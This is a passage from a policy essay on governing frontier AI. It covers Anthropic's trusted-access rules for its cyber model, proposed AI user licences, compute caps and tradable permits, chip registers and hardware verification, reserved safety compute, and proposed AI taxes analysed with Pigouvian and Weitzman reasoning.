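The companies therefore add checks on what happens after approval. With a few exceptions, Anthropic requires users to let it keep records of their activity so that it can look for misuse, which reduces their privacy. OpenAI's hardware keys make it harder for a thief to take over an approved account. Both companies restrict members to systems that they own or have permission to test, although a model often can't identify the owner from the code alone.

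The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists reasons for refusing a genuine applicant. The company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the armed forces, intelligence agencies or the police, and about places where someone could compel a user to share access. These rules address purpose indirectly, by focusing on who might end up with the capability.

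Even good vetting will admit more attackers as a programme grows. Suppose one approved user in 10,000 would misuse the model. If 200 organisations have 25 users each, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 5,000 users would misuse it. Anthropic believes that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At the same rate, 200,000 organisations with five users each would include about 100 people who would misuse the model.

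A developer can also give people a model's results without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which Mythos runs in the background and the customer receives only a list of flaws and suggested patches. Claude Security has worked this way since August, and business customers can use it even if they have never joined the verification programme. A dishonest customer could still upload code to learn about a flaw in it, but could not ask the model to write an attack. Where practical, this seems better than a stricter identity check because it depends less on guessing what customers intend to do.

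### A driver's licence for AI

Trusted access covers a small group of professionals. A more ambitious proposal, the "AI driver's licence", would require anyone using an advanced AI system to hold a licence. In one version, applicants would take an online course of perhaps five to twelve hours on safe and ethical use, then pass an exam. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the requirements, and independent organisations would issue the licences. Governments would audit those organisations and fine companies that served unlicensed users.

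Supporters of licensing users compare it with the rules for cars and guns, which societies allow people to use after some training or a check. They want the licence to be cheap, and would leave out background checks for now because these would make the scheme slower and less popular.

Critics object that any compulsory licence rests on the threat of force, and that governments already tried to control software this way with export rules on cryptography. They expect committees and pressure groups to write arbitrary requirements, which established companies could then use against competitors. Some also dislike the international body because it would give China and Russia a vote on what software people elsewhere may use.

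The first objection applies to every law, including the one against breaking into a power company, so it can't settle the matter alone. The comparison with driving has a more specific weakness. A driving test works because most accidents are caused by bad drivers rather than people who want to crash. AI-assisted attacks are deliberate, and a terrorist can pass a twelve-hour course. Without background checks, the licence would mainly reduce careless use, such as pasting medical records into a chatbot.

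The proposal's scope is also odd, because it would cover systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, mostly for their purpose, such as hiring or marking exams. A teacher would need a licence to use marking software, but a general model that is very good at hacking might not be covered.

### Who each rule leaves out

A developer could ration access by vetting users, giving priority to critical infrastructure, selling to the highest bidder or holding a lottery.

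| Rule | Honest users it leaves out | Attackers it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Those without papers, certificates or a track record | Those who fail the check |
| Priority for critical infrastructure | Small or local organisations, however exposed | Nearly all, apart from insiders |
| Price | Volunteers, charities, poor countries | Those on a small budget |
| Lottery | A random selection | The same proportion as of honest users |

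Vetting favours people who already look like professionals. A small testing firm without an established credential can still get Red Team Access, but it must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers. Independent researchers cannot get that tier, however skilled they are.

Giving priority to infrastructure makes the most of each place when only a few are available, because one repair to widely used software protects everybody who runs it. People left out of Project Glasswing still benefit when Mozilla fixes Firefox, but not when the software is something only they use, like the control system of a town's waterworks. The figure of 100 million people also favours global companies. An electricity grid serving a single European Union country would fall short of it, because no member country has that many inhabitants. However, Anthropic gave the number as an estimate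 for most partners, not as a condition of entry.

If price alone decided who got access, the places would go to the richest users, some of whom are criminals. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A scan that reads 100 million tokens and writes 10 million would cost $1,200, which is trivial for a bank or a ransomware gang but a lot for someone who maintains free software at weekends. Anthropic has partly corrected for this with $35 million in credits for open-source security.

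Neither company's rules include a lottery, and one would be a bad first filter. Its one merit is that nobody can lobby for a better chance. A developer with 500 suitable applicants for 100 places could draw lots so that small organisations did not always lose to famous ones.

### Complaints from India and Europe

Project Glasswing had no Indian members at first. Nasscom, India's software industry association, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide and should be included. The June expansion covered India, though Anthropic didn't name the recipients. In November Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur, announced that it had access to Mythos 5.2, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026).

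Europe's public authorities had a harder time with access. On 2 June, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access. The American export order came ten days later. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) found that the order cut ENISA off, while Cisco and Dragos, two American companies, kept the preview version. Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) reported that US organisations were also the first to get Mythos 5 back.

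ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this followed five months of negotiations with Anthropic. ENISA, which helps protect 27 countries, waited until two successors to the first Mythos model were released or nearly released. For part of that time, the obstacle was a foreign government rather than Anthropic.

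Access has widened considerably since then, mainly because organisations can now apply rather than wait for an invitation. On 30 November Anthropic also opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the American public sector, through a government section of Amazon's cloud (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). But every organisation that wants the top tier, in any country, must still go through a review involving the US government.

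### A company's refusal and a government's order

In some ways these companies have treated users better than the government treated the companies in June. Anthropic publishes its criteria and gives target dates, while Commerce had done neither. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days and keeps access to any lower tier it qualified for. It can also go to OpenAI, whose staff may judge the same evidence differently, or use an open-weight model. An order that binds every developer removes most of those alternatives.

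However, the applicant has no right to appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and customers cannot vote its managers out. A government, by contrast, must normally cite a statute when it refuses a licence, and a court can overrule it.

The companies also have a commercial interest in who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how access to models has become a competitive advantage in security, alongside talent and data. Anthropic decides which security firms may build on Mythos and also sells Claude Security, so it may be vetting its own competitors. Nobody has shown that it has refused a rival for that reason, but applicants have no way to find out whether it has. A public regulator would have its own biases, but it usually wouldn't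 be selling a competing product.

Specialized Access mixes the two kinds of decision. If Anthropic turns down a European grid operator after consulting American officials, the operator may not know who objected. It has no official decision to challenge in court, and the officials can say the choice was the company's. A competing developer may also refuse if it consults the same officials. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with company and public-sector members, might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. Such a body could also hear appeals if the developers agreed to follow its rulings.

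## Can computing power be capped or traded?

A government can cap computing power by limiting the chips that a company or country may buy, or the number of operations that may go into one model. The US government dropped its country quotas for chips before anyone had to comply. There are several proposals for a market in compute permits, but nobody has set one up yet. Unlike trusted access, a compute cap doesn't depend on guessing what users intend, because officials mostly have to count chips or operations. But a model's danger depends on more than computing power, so developers can obey a cap and still build more dangerous models every year.

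### Ceilings, allowances and markets

People use "compute cap" for three different rules:

- A *run ceiling* limits the operations that go into training one model. A developer can still train as many models below the ceiling as it likes.
- An *allowance* limits all the compute that one company or country may have. The holder decides whether to spend it on one large model or a hundred small ones.
- A *tradable total* fixes the sum for everybody and lets companies buy and sell shares of it.

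Suppose a company owns enough chips to perform 10^27 operations a year. A limit of 10^26 operations per training run would let it train ten models of that size a year, but none larger. An annual allowance of 10^26 operations would let it use only a tenth of its computing power, for training and serving customers combined. Under a cap on total computing with tradable permits, it could keep all its chips running if it bought enough permits from other companies.

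### The American quota by country

The Biden administration announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion a week before leaving office. The rule combined allowances for countries with a licence. Harithas (2025), a think-tank analyst, suggested it might be the most ambitious use of technology in statecraft in modern history.

Exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the buyer's home country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes three tiers of countries. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan and Britain, would have faced almost no limits. China, Russia, Iran and 20 other places could have expected a refusal. Every other country, including India and Brazil, would have had a quota equal to about 50,000 high-end GPUs, the chips that train and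 run most AI models.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally have approved licences until a country reached its quota and refused all licences after that, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). But several kinds of purchase would not have counted towards the quota.

| Buyer in a middle-tier country | Limit, in high-end GPUs | Counts towards the country's quota? |
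|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a small order | About 1,700 a year | No |
| Ordinary buyer with a licence | 50,000 for the whole country, or 100,000 if its government signs an agreement with Washington | Yes |
| Local company that passes a security review | 320,000 over two years | No |
| American or allied company that passes a security review | 7% of the company's own AI chips in any one such country | No |

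The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the figure of 320,000, which means that one approved local company could have bought more than six times its country's quota. The quota therefore restricted only buyers who had not passed the review. It did more to push data-centre owners into accepting American security rules than to limit how much compute a country could have.

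The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies from the top tier that stored such weights securely could export them without a licence to anywhere outside the bottom tier. Other companies could expect to be refused a licence. Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model weaker than the best open one, because a better model was already free to download. Perkins Coie put the threshold at roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time, so the weights licence applied to no existing model.

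Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the rule essential for competing with China and stopping chip smuggling. The Trump administration thought it would stifle American companies. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the administration announced it was withdrawing the rule in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* notes that the government still had not formally repealed the rule eight months later.

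The measures that followed are narrower. Since January 2026 BIS has reviewed case by case any applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) traces this to a deal under which the US government receives 25% of the revenue, which adds a price to the licence. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, an article by the data-centre services company Introl, also reports a quota, under which sales of each product to China may not exceed half its American volume. If Nvidia sold a million H200s in the US, Chinese customers could buy 500,000, ten times the basic quota that the 2025 rule gave India. The November 2026 rules on remote access deal with a different gap, the renting of chips abroad.

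### How a market in compute would work

Economists like tradable permits because they achieve a given reduction at the lowest cost. Suppose two companies each use 100 units of compute, and a regulator wants to cut the total from 200 to 140. Company A can cut a unit for $1 million by moving customers to smaller models, while company B loses $4 million in business for each unit it cuts. If each company must cut 30 units, the total cost is $150 million.

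Now suppose the regulator gives each company 70 permits and lets them trade. A cuts 60 units and sells its 30 spare permits to B, so the same reduction costs only $60 million. At $2 million a permit, A is $30 million better off than under equal cuts, and B is $60 million better off. The regulator doesn't need to know either company's costs, which both would have a reason to exaggerate.

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a market of this kind for inference, the computing a model does when it answers users. They leave out training because they think a cap on it would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. They mainly want to reduce emissions and help academics and small companies compete, though they also argue that it is dangerous for a few companies to control the most powerful AI.

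Each company would get free permits under a formula borrowed from carbon markets, *A* = *O* × *B* × *C*. *O* is the amount of computing the company does, *B* is a benchmark for how much energy a unit of computing should take, and *C* is an adjustment that the regulator can lower for companies that break the rules. If *B* and *C* are both 1, a company that does 100 units of computing gets 100 permits. If it needs only 80 units of energy, it can sell the other 20 permits or save them for later years. A rival that needs 125 units of energy for the same computing has to buy 25 permits or pay a heavy penalty. The permits are free because Bornstein and Bedi expect companies to move abroad if they have to pay for them.

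They claim to prove that companies would do less computing under this system. In their model, a company weighs better performance against a cost *a* for each operation. Trading adds the permit price *b*, because each operation uses up a permit that the company could have sold. The best amount of computing for the company then falls from (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) to (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)), where *k* describes how performance depends on computing. If *k* and *a* are both 1 and *b* is 3, the company does half as much computing. A company with enough free permits can also end up better off than without the scheme.

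However, the proof takes the permit price as given. In a real market, the price depends on the supply of permits and can collapse if the regulator hands out too many. This happened in the early years of the European carbon market, before regulators tightened the cap (Christoph 2026, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*). Bornstein and Bedi's formula makes an oversupply likely, because a company that doubles its computing gets twice as many permits. The scheme rewards efficiency, but it does not fix the total number of permits unless the regulator keeps adjusting the formula. It could also make AI more dangerous, because a company could move the chips it saves on inference to training, which the scheme does not cap.

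Christoph's own proposal is closer to a safety measure. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs, and riskier developers would need more permits for the same run. If independent evaluators gave a careful developer a multiplier of 0.5 and a careless one a multiplier of 2, the careless one would need four times as many permits. Both would then have a financial reason to invest in safeguards. But the evaluators would have to choose the multiplier, at least provisionally, before the model existed. A low multiplier would also let the careful developer train a larger model, which might be dangerous despite its safeguards.

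Plan A, a scenario that Larsen and colleagues published in 2026, applies the idea to robots as well. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes how a group of countries would cap the production of robots and compute, auction permits and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. The charge would be hard to evade because companies would have to pay it before building anything. The cap would still let production grow fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in five years. A review of the scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, predicts that this will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, since there is no obvious balance for the countries to settle on.

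### When one company buys all the permits

Suppose ten companies each hold permits for 10^26 FLOP of training. One of them buys the other nine companies' permits and uses all 10^27 FLOP on a single run. The total is unchanged, but the largest model is now trained with ten times as much computing as any of the ten could have used without trading. A permit market is meant to move permits to the company that will pay the most for them, which may well be the one planning the most ambitious model.

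Letting companies save permits has a similar effect. A company that receives permits for 10^26 FLOP a year and saves them all can do a run of 10^27 FLOP after ten years without buying any.

This is better in some respects, because nine competitors have dropped out of the race, at least for now, and the regulator has only one laboratory to watch. But a cap on total computing power does not control the danger if it comes from what the most capable model can do.

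The obvious solution is a run ceiling, so that companies can trade freely but nobody may put more than 10^26 FLOP into one model. A softer rule would make the number of permits needed rise faster than the size of the run. If a run ten times as large needed a hundred times as many permits, the buyer in the example could reach only about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Either rule gives up some of the savings from trade, because it prevents purchases that companies would have found worthwhile. The cap on the total would still have other uses, such as limiting how many copies of a model can work at once.

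### How fast does a ceiling loosen?

A fixed ceiling on the computing used in a training run gets weaker over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer who stays just below a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP could, after two years, train a model that would originally have needed about 9 × 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that figure rises to about 3.6 × 10^27.

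Nobody knows the true rate very precisely. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months, or a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement a year. Their data on language models ended in 2023, and the rate may have changed since. If a regulator lowered the ceiling threefold each year but the true improvement was sixfold, the ceiling would be four times too high after two years.

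*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel should revise the threshold regularly. Whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before, the panel could lower the threshold to match. The European Commission can already update the threshold in the EU's AI Act without full approval from Parliament. But each reduction would extend the rule to more developers, including some with far less money than the companies it was meant for.

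The Diffusion rule would have moved its threshold for weights in the opposite direction, exempting more closed models as open-weight models improved. That makes sense for a government that wants to keep its lead over foreign rivals, but not for one that wants to stop anyone from building a model above a certain capability.

A ceiling on training also misses inference, the computing a model does after training to answer queries, which OpenAI used to improve o1's answers. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average query to a model with half a trillion weights takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. Even if the model works on a question for a hundred times as long, it uses less than a billionth of the computing in a 10^26 FLOP training run. But 2.5 billion average queries a day, their figure for OpenAI, add up to about 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year, seven times as much as that training run. An allowance of chips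 covers both training and inference, but the company can still move chips from one to the other.

### Who would count the chips?

Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the AI supply chain is easier to monitor than the nuclear one. Many stages of the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He proposes a register that gives every advanced chip a unique number and records who holds it, with random audits.

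A register shows where the chips are, which is enough to enforce an allowance by country. To enforce a run ceiling, inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Belfield suggests that the largest data centres should give auditors detailed but anonymised reports of their use. An auditor could check these reports by sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is working on.

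A third method, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) discusses alongside chip tracking, is to build limits into the hardware. Besides putting a counter in each chip, designers would have to limit how many chips can work together, because each chip in a run on ten thousand does only a ten-thousandth of the work.

Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, combine these methods in a proposal for a "Compute Pause Button". Despite the name, it is not a single switch. It is a system of controls that would let governments stop training above a threshold by making the necessary compute unavailable:

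- *Hardware*: chips with tamper-proof FLOP limits, restrictions on how they connect, or licences that they need in order to operate.
- *Tracking*: a global register of chips, and sellers who check the identity of their customers.
- *Law*: export controls and quotas on chip production.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to income tax. Employers withhold the tax before they pay wages, and auditors later look for people who paid too little. In the same way, the hardware would block most forbidden runs, and inspectors would look for the rest. They concede that some of the mechanisms, particularly the hardware ones, are not ready, and that the political will may be lacking too. Inspections could also leak sensitive information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a full draft treaty, lists such leaks among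 the drawbacks of its proposal.

The records would have to be very accurate. As the earlier example showed, ten thousand fast chips can complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about four months. If the world's register held ten million such chips, a cheat would need to hide only one in a thousand. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after two years about 1,100 chips, or one in nine thousand, could train an equally good model in the same time. Ordinary home computers are a smaller worry for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that even the Chinese government could not secretly enlist the 5–10% of the world's computers a serious project would need.

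A cap that works for years could also make a later breach more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that under Plan A companies would keep accumulating chips and publishing new algorithms, including some too dangerous to use. A company or country that broke the agreement could apply all the forbidden algorithms at once, and might have superintelligence within a week. This is an argument for limiting the stock of chips as well as their use.

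### Reserving compute for safety research

A quota can also be a minimum. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that, over the next four years, it would devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to research on keeping superintelligent AI under control. Bengio and colleagues (2024) called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether paying customers or the researchers who make models more capable should give up compute for safety research.

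Gan, an economist, models a laboratory that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety research. At full speed, the laboratory takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Taking compute from customers gives them a worse service but leaves the research on schedule. Taking it from capability research slows progress, but halving its share reduces the pace by only about 29%. The delay gives safety researchers more time, but it also lengthens the period in which dangerous models are in use and makes customers wait longer for better models.

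The better source of compute depends on whether the research chips can serve customers when the work is finished. If they all can, the customers' share rises to 95%. Any delay then harms customers a lot, so it is better to take the compute from them at the start. If none of the chips can switch, the customers' share stays at 45%, delay does little harm, and capability research should contribute too. The dividing line in Gan's main scenario is 63.5%.

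That line depends heavily on the starting shares. Gan notes that in one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, capability research is the cheaper source even if all its chips can later serve customers.

In the main scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months. The extra safety work comes mostly at the beginning, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger in every later month. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic starting assumption. These numbers depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research makes models safer, which nobody has measured, and Gan does not present them as forecasts.

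A minimum for safety research would also be harder to enforce than a cap. Cloud providers can see whether chips are training a model or serving users, but telling safety research from capability research is much harder. A laboratory could therefore meet part of its quota by relabelling projects, and sometimes the new label would be accurate. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell.

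## Would a tax on AI make it safer?

Unlike a cap on compute, a tax lets each developer decide how much to buy. Economists often recommend taxing pollution because factories that can reduce it cheaply will do so and the rest will pay the tax. A tax on AI could work the same way if officials knew how much danger each developer was adding. At present they can only guess, and most of the politicians who want to tax AI want to spend the revenue on something other than safety.

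### Setting the tax equal to the harm

A Pigouvian tax sets the charge on each extra unit of an activity equal to the harm that unit does to others. The economist Arthur Pigou made the case for such taxes in 1920. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) describe three ways a company may respond. It can do less of the taxed activity, replace it with something less harmful, or raise its prices so that its customers buy less.

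The harm from a frontier model is mostly a risk, so the tax has to equal the expected harm, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by its cost. Suppose a training run adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost other people $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the developer should pay a tax of $1 billion. It will then train the model only if it expects the model to be worth more than $1 billion after its other costs. Because the developer pays beforehand, the tax avoids the two weaknesses of liability, which are that no company could pay for the whole disaster and that victims might be unable to trace it to its source.

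The difficulty is the 1 in 10,000, which nobody knows how to measure. If the chance could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, the tax could be almost anything:

| Chance that the run causes the catastrophe | Tax |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion |

The lowest of these taxes would hardly matter to a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. The highest would stop every developer, so it would work as a ban, like the old tax on matches. Averaging the three figures doesn't help much, because the result depends mainly on how seriously officials take the most pessimistic one. If they think the three equally likely, the average chance is about 1 in 300 and the tax is about $34 billion, nearly all of it because of that figure.

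Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that Pigouvian taxes fail to produce the best outcome in their model because developers disagree about the danger and a regulator cannot observe what each of them believes. This could happen if an accident would also ruin the developer, since a company that believes in the danger would already be holding back and would need a different tax from one that dismisses it. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend testing instead. The regulator would first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use what it learned to decide whether the public may have the model.

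### Why AI is not like carbon

Sammet and Wale proposed a tax on AI for a hackathon on slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that is as broadly capable as a person. A developer would pay in proportion to the number of weights in its model multiplied by the amount of training data. At their example rate, a developer would pay $1 billion for a model with 175 billion weights, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. That is about 200 times what they think GPT-3 cost to train. The developer of a small program that detects skin cancer would pay very little. Sammet and Wale compare their proposal with carbon taxes, which can charge every emitter the same rate because a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whoever emits it.

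The number of operations in a training run also grows roughly with weights times data, so this tax is close to a flat rate per FLOP. A reader commenting on the proposal explains why such a rate suits carbon better than AI. A thousand motorists do a thousand times as much harm as one, so they should pay a thousand times as much tax in total. But the first AI model with a dangerous capability may add most of the danger, while later models that match it add only a little.

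Suppose the first such model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe, and nine imitators of the same size add 1 in a million each. The first developer should pay $1 billion and each imitator $10 million, for a total of $1.09 billion. A flat rate per FLOP that raised the same total would charge each of the ten $109 million. The first would pay about a ninth of what it should, and each imitator about eleven times what it should.

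Charging the leader more is complicated because the right tax depends partly on what other companies would have done, which officials cannot look up. If a rival would have trained the same model two months later, the leader has only brought the danger forward by two months and arguably owes much less than $1 billion. An imitator can also be more dangerous than the leader, for example if it publishes its model's weights.

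### What a tax does to an attacker

Unlike a tax on training, a tax on use would reach the people who misuse models, but it would hardly deter them. At $20 per million, 100 million output tokens cost $2,000. A 10% tax would add $200, and the 2% starting rate in Representative Greg Casar's token bill would add $40. A gang that expects to make $50,000 from a fraud would pay either amount.

The tax would have to be 2,500% to take away the gang's $50,000. A student who spends $20 a month on the same service would then pay $520. The gang could also avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on its own hardware.

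A sales tax also does little about loss of control. When a developer tests an unreleased model, or uses it to write code for the next one, it makes no sale, so these uses would normally be untaxed even though they may be the most dangerous.

### Should the government fix the price or the quantity?

The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). He assumed that a regulator has to choose a tax or a quota before knowing exactly how much companies gain from the activity. If compute turns out to be more valuable than expected, a quota stops companies from using more of it, and they lose the gains. Under a tax they do use more, but they also do more harm. For a harmful activity, his result comes to this:

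Δ = σ² × (*b* − *h*) / (2*b*²)

- Δ is the average advantage of the tax over the quota, in money. If it is negative, the quota is better.
- σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the value of one more unit of compute.
- *b* is how fast that value falls as companies use more compute.
- *h* is how fast the harm from one more unit rises as companies use more.

Since σ² and *b*² are always positive, the tax is better than the quota when *b* is larger than *h*, and worse when it is smaller. Suppose the regulator is typically wrong by $10 million a unit, so σ² is 100, and *b* is 2. If *h* is 1, the tax is better by $12.5 million on average. If *h* is 10, the quota is better by $100 million. In the second case, a company that values each unit of compute at $10 million more than expected uses five more units under the tax. It gains $25 million after paying the tax, but the extra harm exceeds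 the extra tax by $125 million.

Each extra tonne of carbon emitted in a year does about as much harm as the last, because warming depends on emissions built up over many decades. Many economists therefore prefer a carbon tax to a quota. If AI has a threshold, such as a size of training run above which models can help to make a pandemic virus, harm rises very steeply near that point. A quota is then much better than a tax, provided it limits the size of each run and not only the total across runs.

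But this argument works only if the regulator knows roughly where the threshold is. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 units. Each extra unit adds the same 1% chance of crossing it, so the expected harm from one more unit stays constant. That makes *h* zero, and a tax is better under the formula. The usual case for a ceiling on training is therefore weaker than it looks, unless tests can show where the danger begins.

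Sammet and Wale ran into the same problem with a tax that would rise very steeply near the model size they thought dangerous, so they preferred one that rises in proportion to the number of weights. If researchers found a way to build the same dangerous model with half the weights, a proportional tax of $1 trillion would fall to $500 billion, which is still unaffordable, while a steep tax might fall by a factor of a million.

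In Weitzman's formula, uncertainty about the harm does not affect the choice between a tax and a cap, as long as it is independent of uncertainty about the gains. A regulator who misjudges the danger by a factor of a thousand will set a bad tax, but the same mistake would produce an equally bad cap. So the enormous range of possible taxes in the earlier table is not by itself a reason to choose a cap.

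### What the proposed taxes are for

Few politicians have proposed a tax meant to prevent a catastrophe. The token tax that Casar introduced in August 2026 with Representatives Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee would pay for jobs building homes and infrastructure and caring for children and the elderly. Osmonbekov reports that Bill Gates has also called for taxes on tokens and robots, because he thinks the present system nudges companies to replace people with machines.

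Senator Ron Wyden's draft would tax the gross revenue of data centres. Mayer Brown notes that the rate is "to be determined" but would be higher for data centres that serve hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. The draft would also stop data centres from using bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of new equipment from its taxable profit in the first year. Some of the money raised by the tax would help workers who lose their jobs to AI.

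| Proposal | What it taxes | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Casar's bill | Value of tokens, or AI revenue | Public jobs |
| Wyden's draft | Data centres' revenue | Displaced workers, local disruption |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren's plan | Energy used by data centres | Health care, jobs and education |
| Senator Bernie Moreno's bill | Data centres that receive state or local tax breaks | Cancelling out the tax breaks |
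| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | Half the shares of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, once | Public ownership |
| Sammet and Wale | Weights times training data | Slowing the most general models |

None of these taxes would be lower for a safer model of the same size. Even under Sammet and Wale's tax, whose main purpose is safety, a developer can reduce its bill only by making the model smaller or training it on less data.

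Ramzanali's October 2026 survey for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator covers 34 taxes. Ten fall on data centres, ten on AI companies and their products, four on employers who automate, three on data and two on chips. The other five are general reforms such as a wealth tax. The survey's stated aims include discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, but its summary does not mention misuse or loss of control.

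Ramzanali's main argument is about fairness in the tax code. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit, so they pay no federal corporate income tax. Five of the large companies that supply or distribute AI received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, so the government will be short of money if machines replace many workers. These are good reasons to consider a tax on AI, but the tax would be the same on a dangerous model as on a harmless one with the same sales.

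A tax on data centres' electricity could make AI less safe. An owner who pays more for power has a reason to look for more efficient ways to train models, which can let the same number of chips produce a more capable model. Neighbours would still benefit from the lower demand for power. Faivre and Cen point to Ohio, where one utility told residential customers to expect bills $27 higher in June 2025, partly because of data centres.

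Officials can more easily see whether a tax on AI is protecting jobs than whether it is making AI safer. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, argue that any fixed tax on AI is fragile, because nobody yet knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or make them more productive. They would tax automation when real wages fall and subsidise it when real wages rise. Officials have no equally good measure for adjusting a safety tax. They could raise it after a serious accident, but an accident that killed everyone would leave no chance to do so.

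Congress may still find a tax easier to pass than a licence. Through budget reconciliation, the Senate can approve tax laws by a simple majority, without the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. The incoming Democratic majority could pass one without Republican help, though the president could veto it. Senate rules exclude measures from reconciliation if they affect the budget only incidentally, so a tax on AI tokens that raises billions would fit better than one intended to stop dangerous training runs.

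Mayer Brown thinks Congress is unlikely to pass a data-centre tax as a separate law but could add one to a larger bill. Congress needs more than $100 billion for its highway programme, for example, and data centres are unpopular. In a CBS exit poll in November, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

### Paying for oversight

Faivre and Cen give the best argument for a tax that doesn't depend on measuring the danger. They think governments have three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to move money to the people who bear the costs, and to pay for regulators. Only discouraging harm requires an accurate price.

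Many proposals for overseeing AI require testers and auditors whom nobody has funded. A 2% tax on token sales would raise $20 million from every $1 billion sold, twice the yearly budget of the federal testing centre. Officials could collect it using inspectors and ordinary tax returns, which small companies already know how to file. Tobacco manufacturers already pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's work on their products.

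The tax revenue would fund testing only if the law required it. Casar's bill would spend the revenue on jobs, and a future Congress could cut the testing budget however much the tax raised. A regulator whose funding depends on the industry's sales might also hesitate to stop a popular product, although fixing its share of the revenue by law would reduce that risk.

For catastrophic risks from large models, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits. This avoids setting a FLOP threshold, which companies could restructure to stay under. But equally profitable companies would pay the same tax however careful they were, and a frontier developer that is losing money would pay nothing. Faivre and Cen also warn that companies may come to see the tax as permission to take the risk. I think this matters more for release than for training, because a developer that has paid the tax is likely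 to be in a hurry to earn the money back.

### Would more expensive compute lead to more safety?

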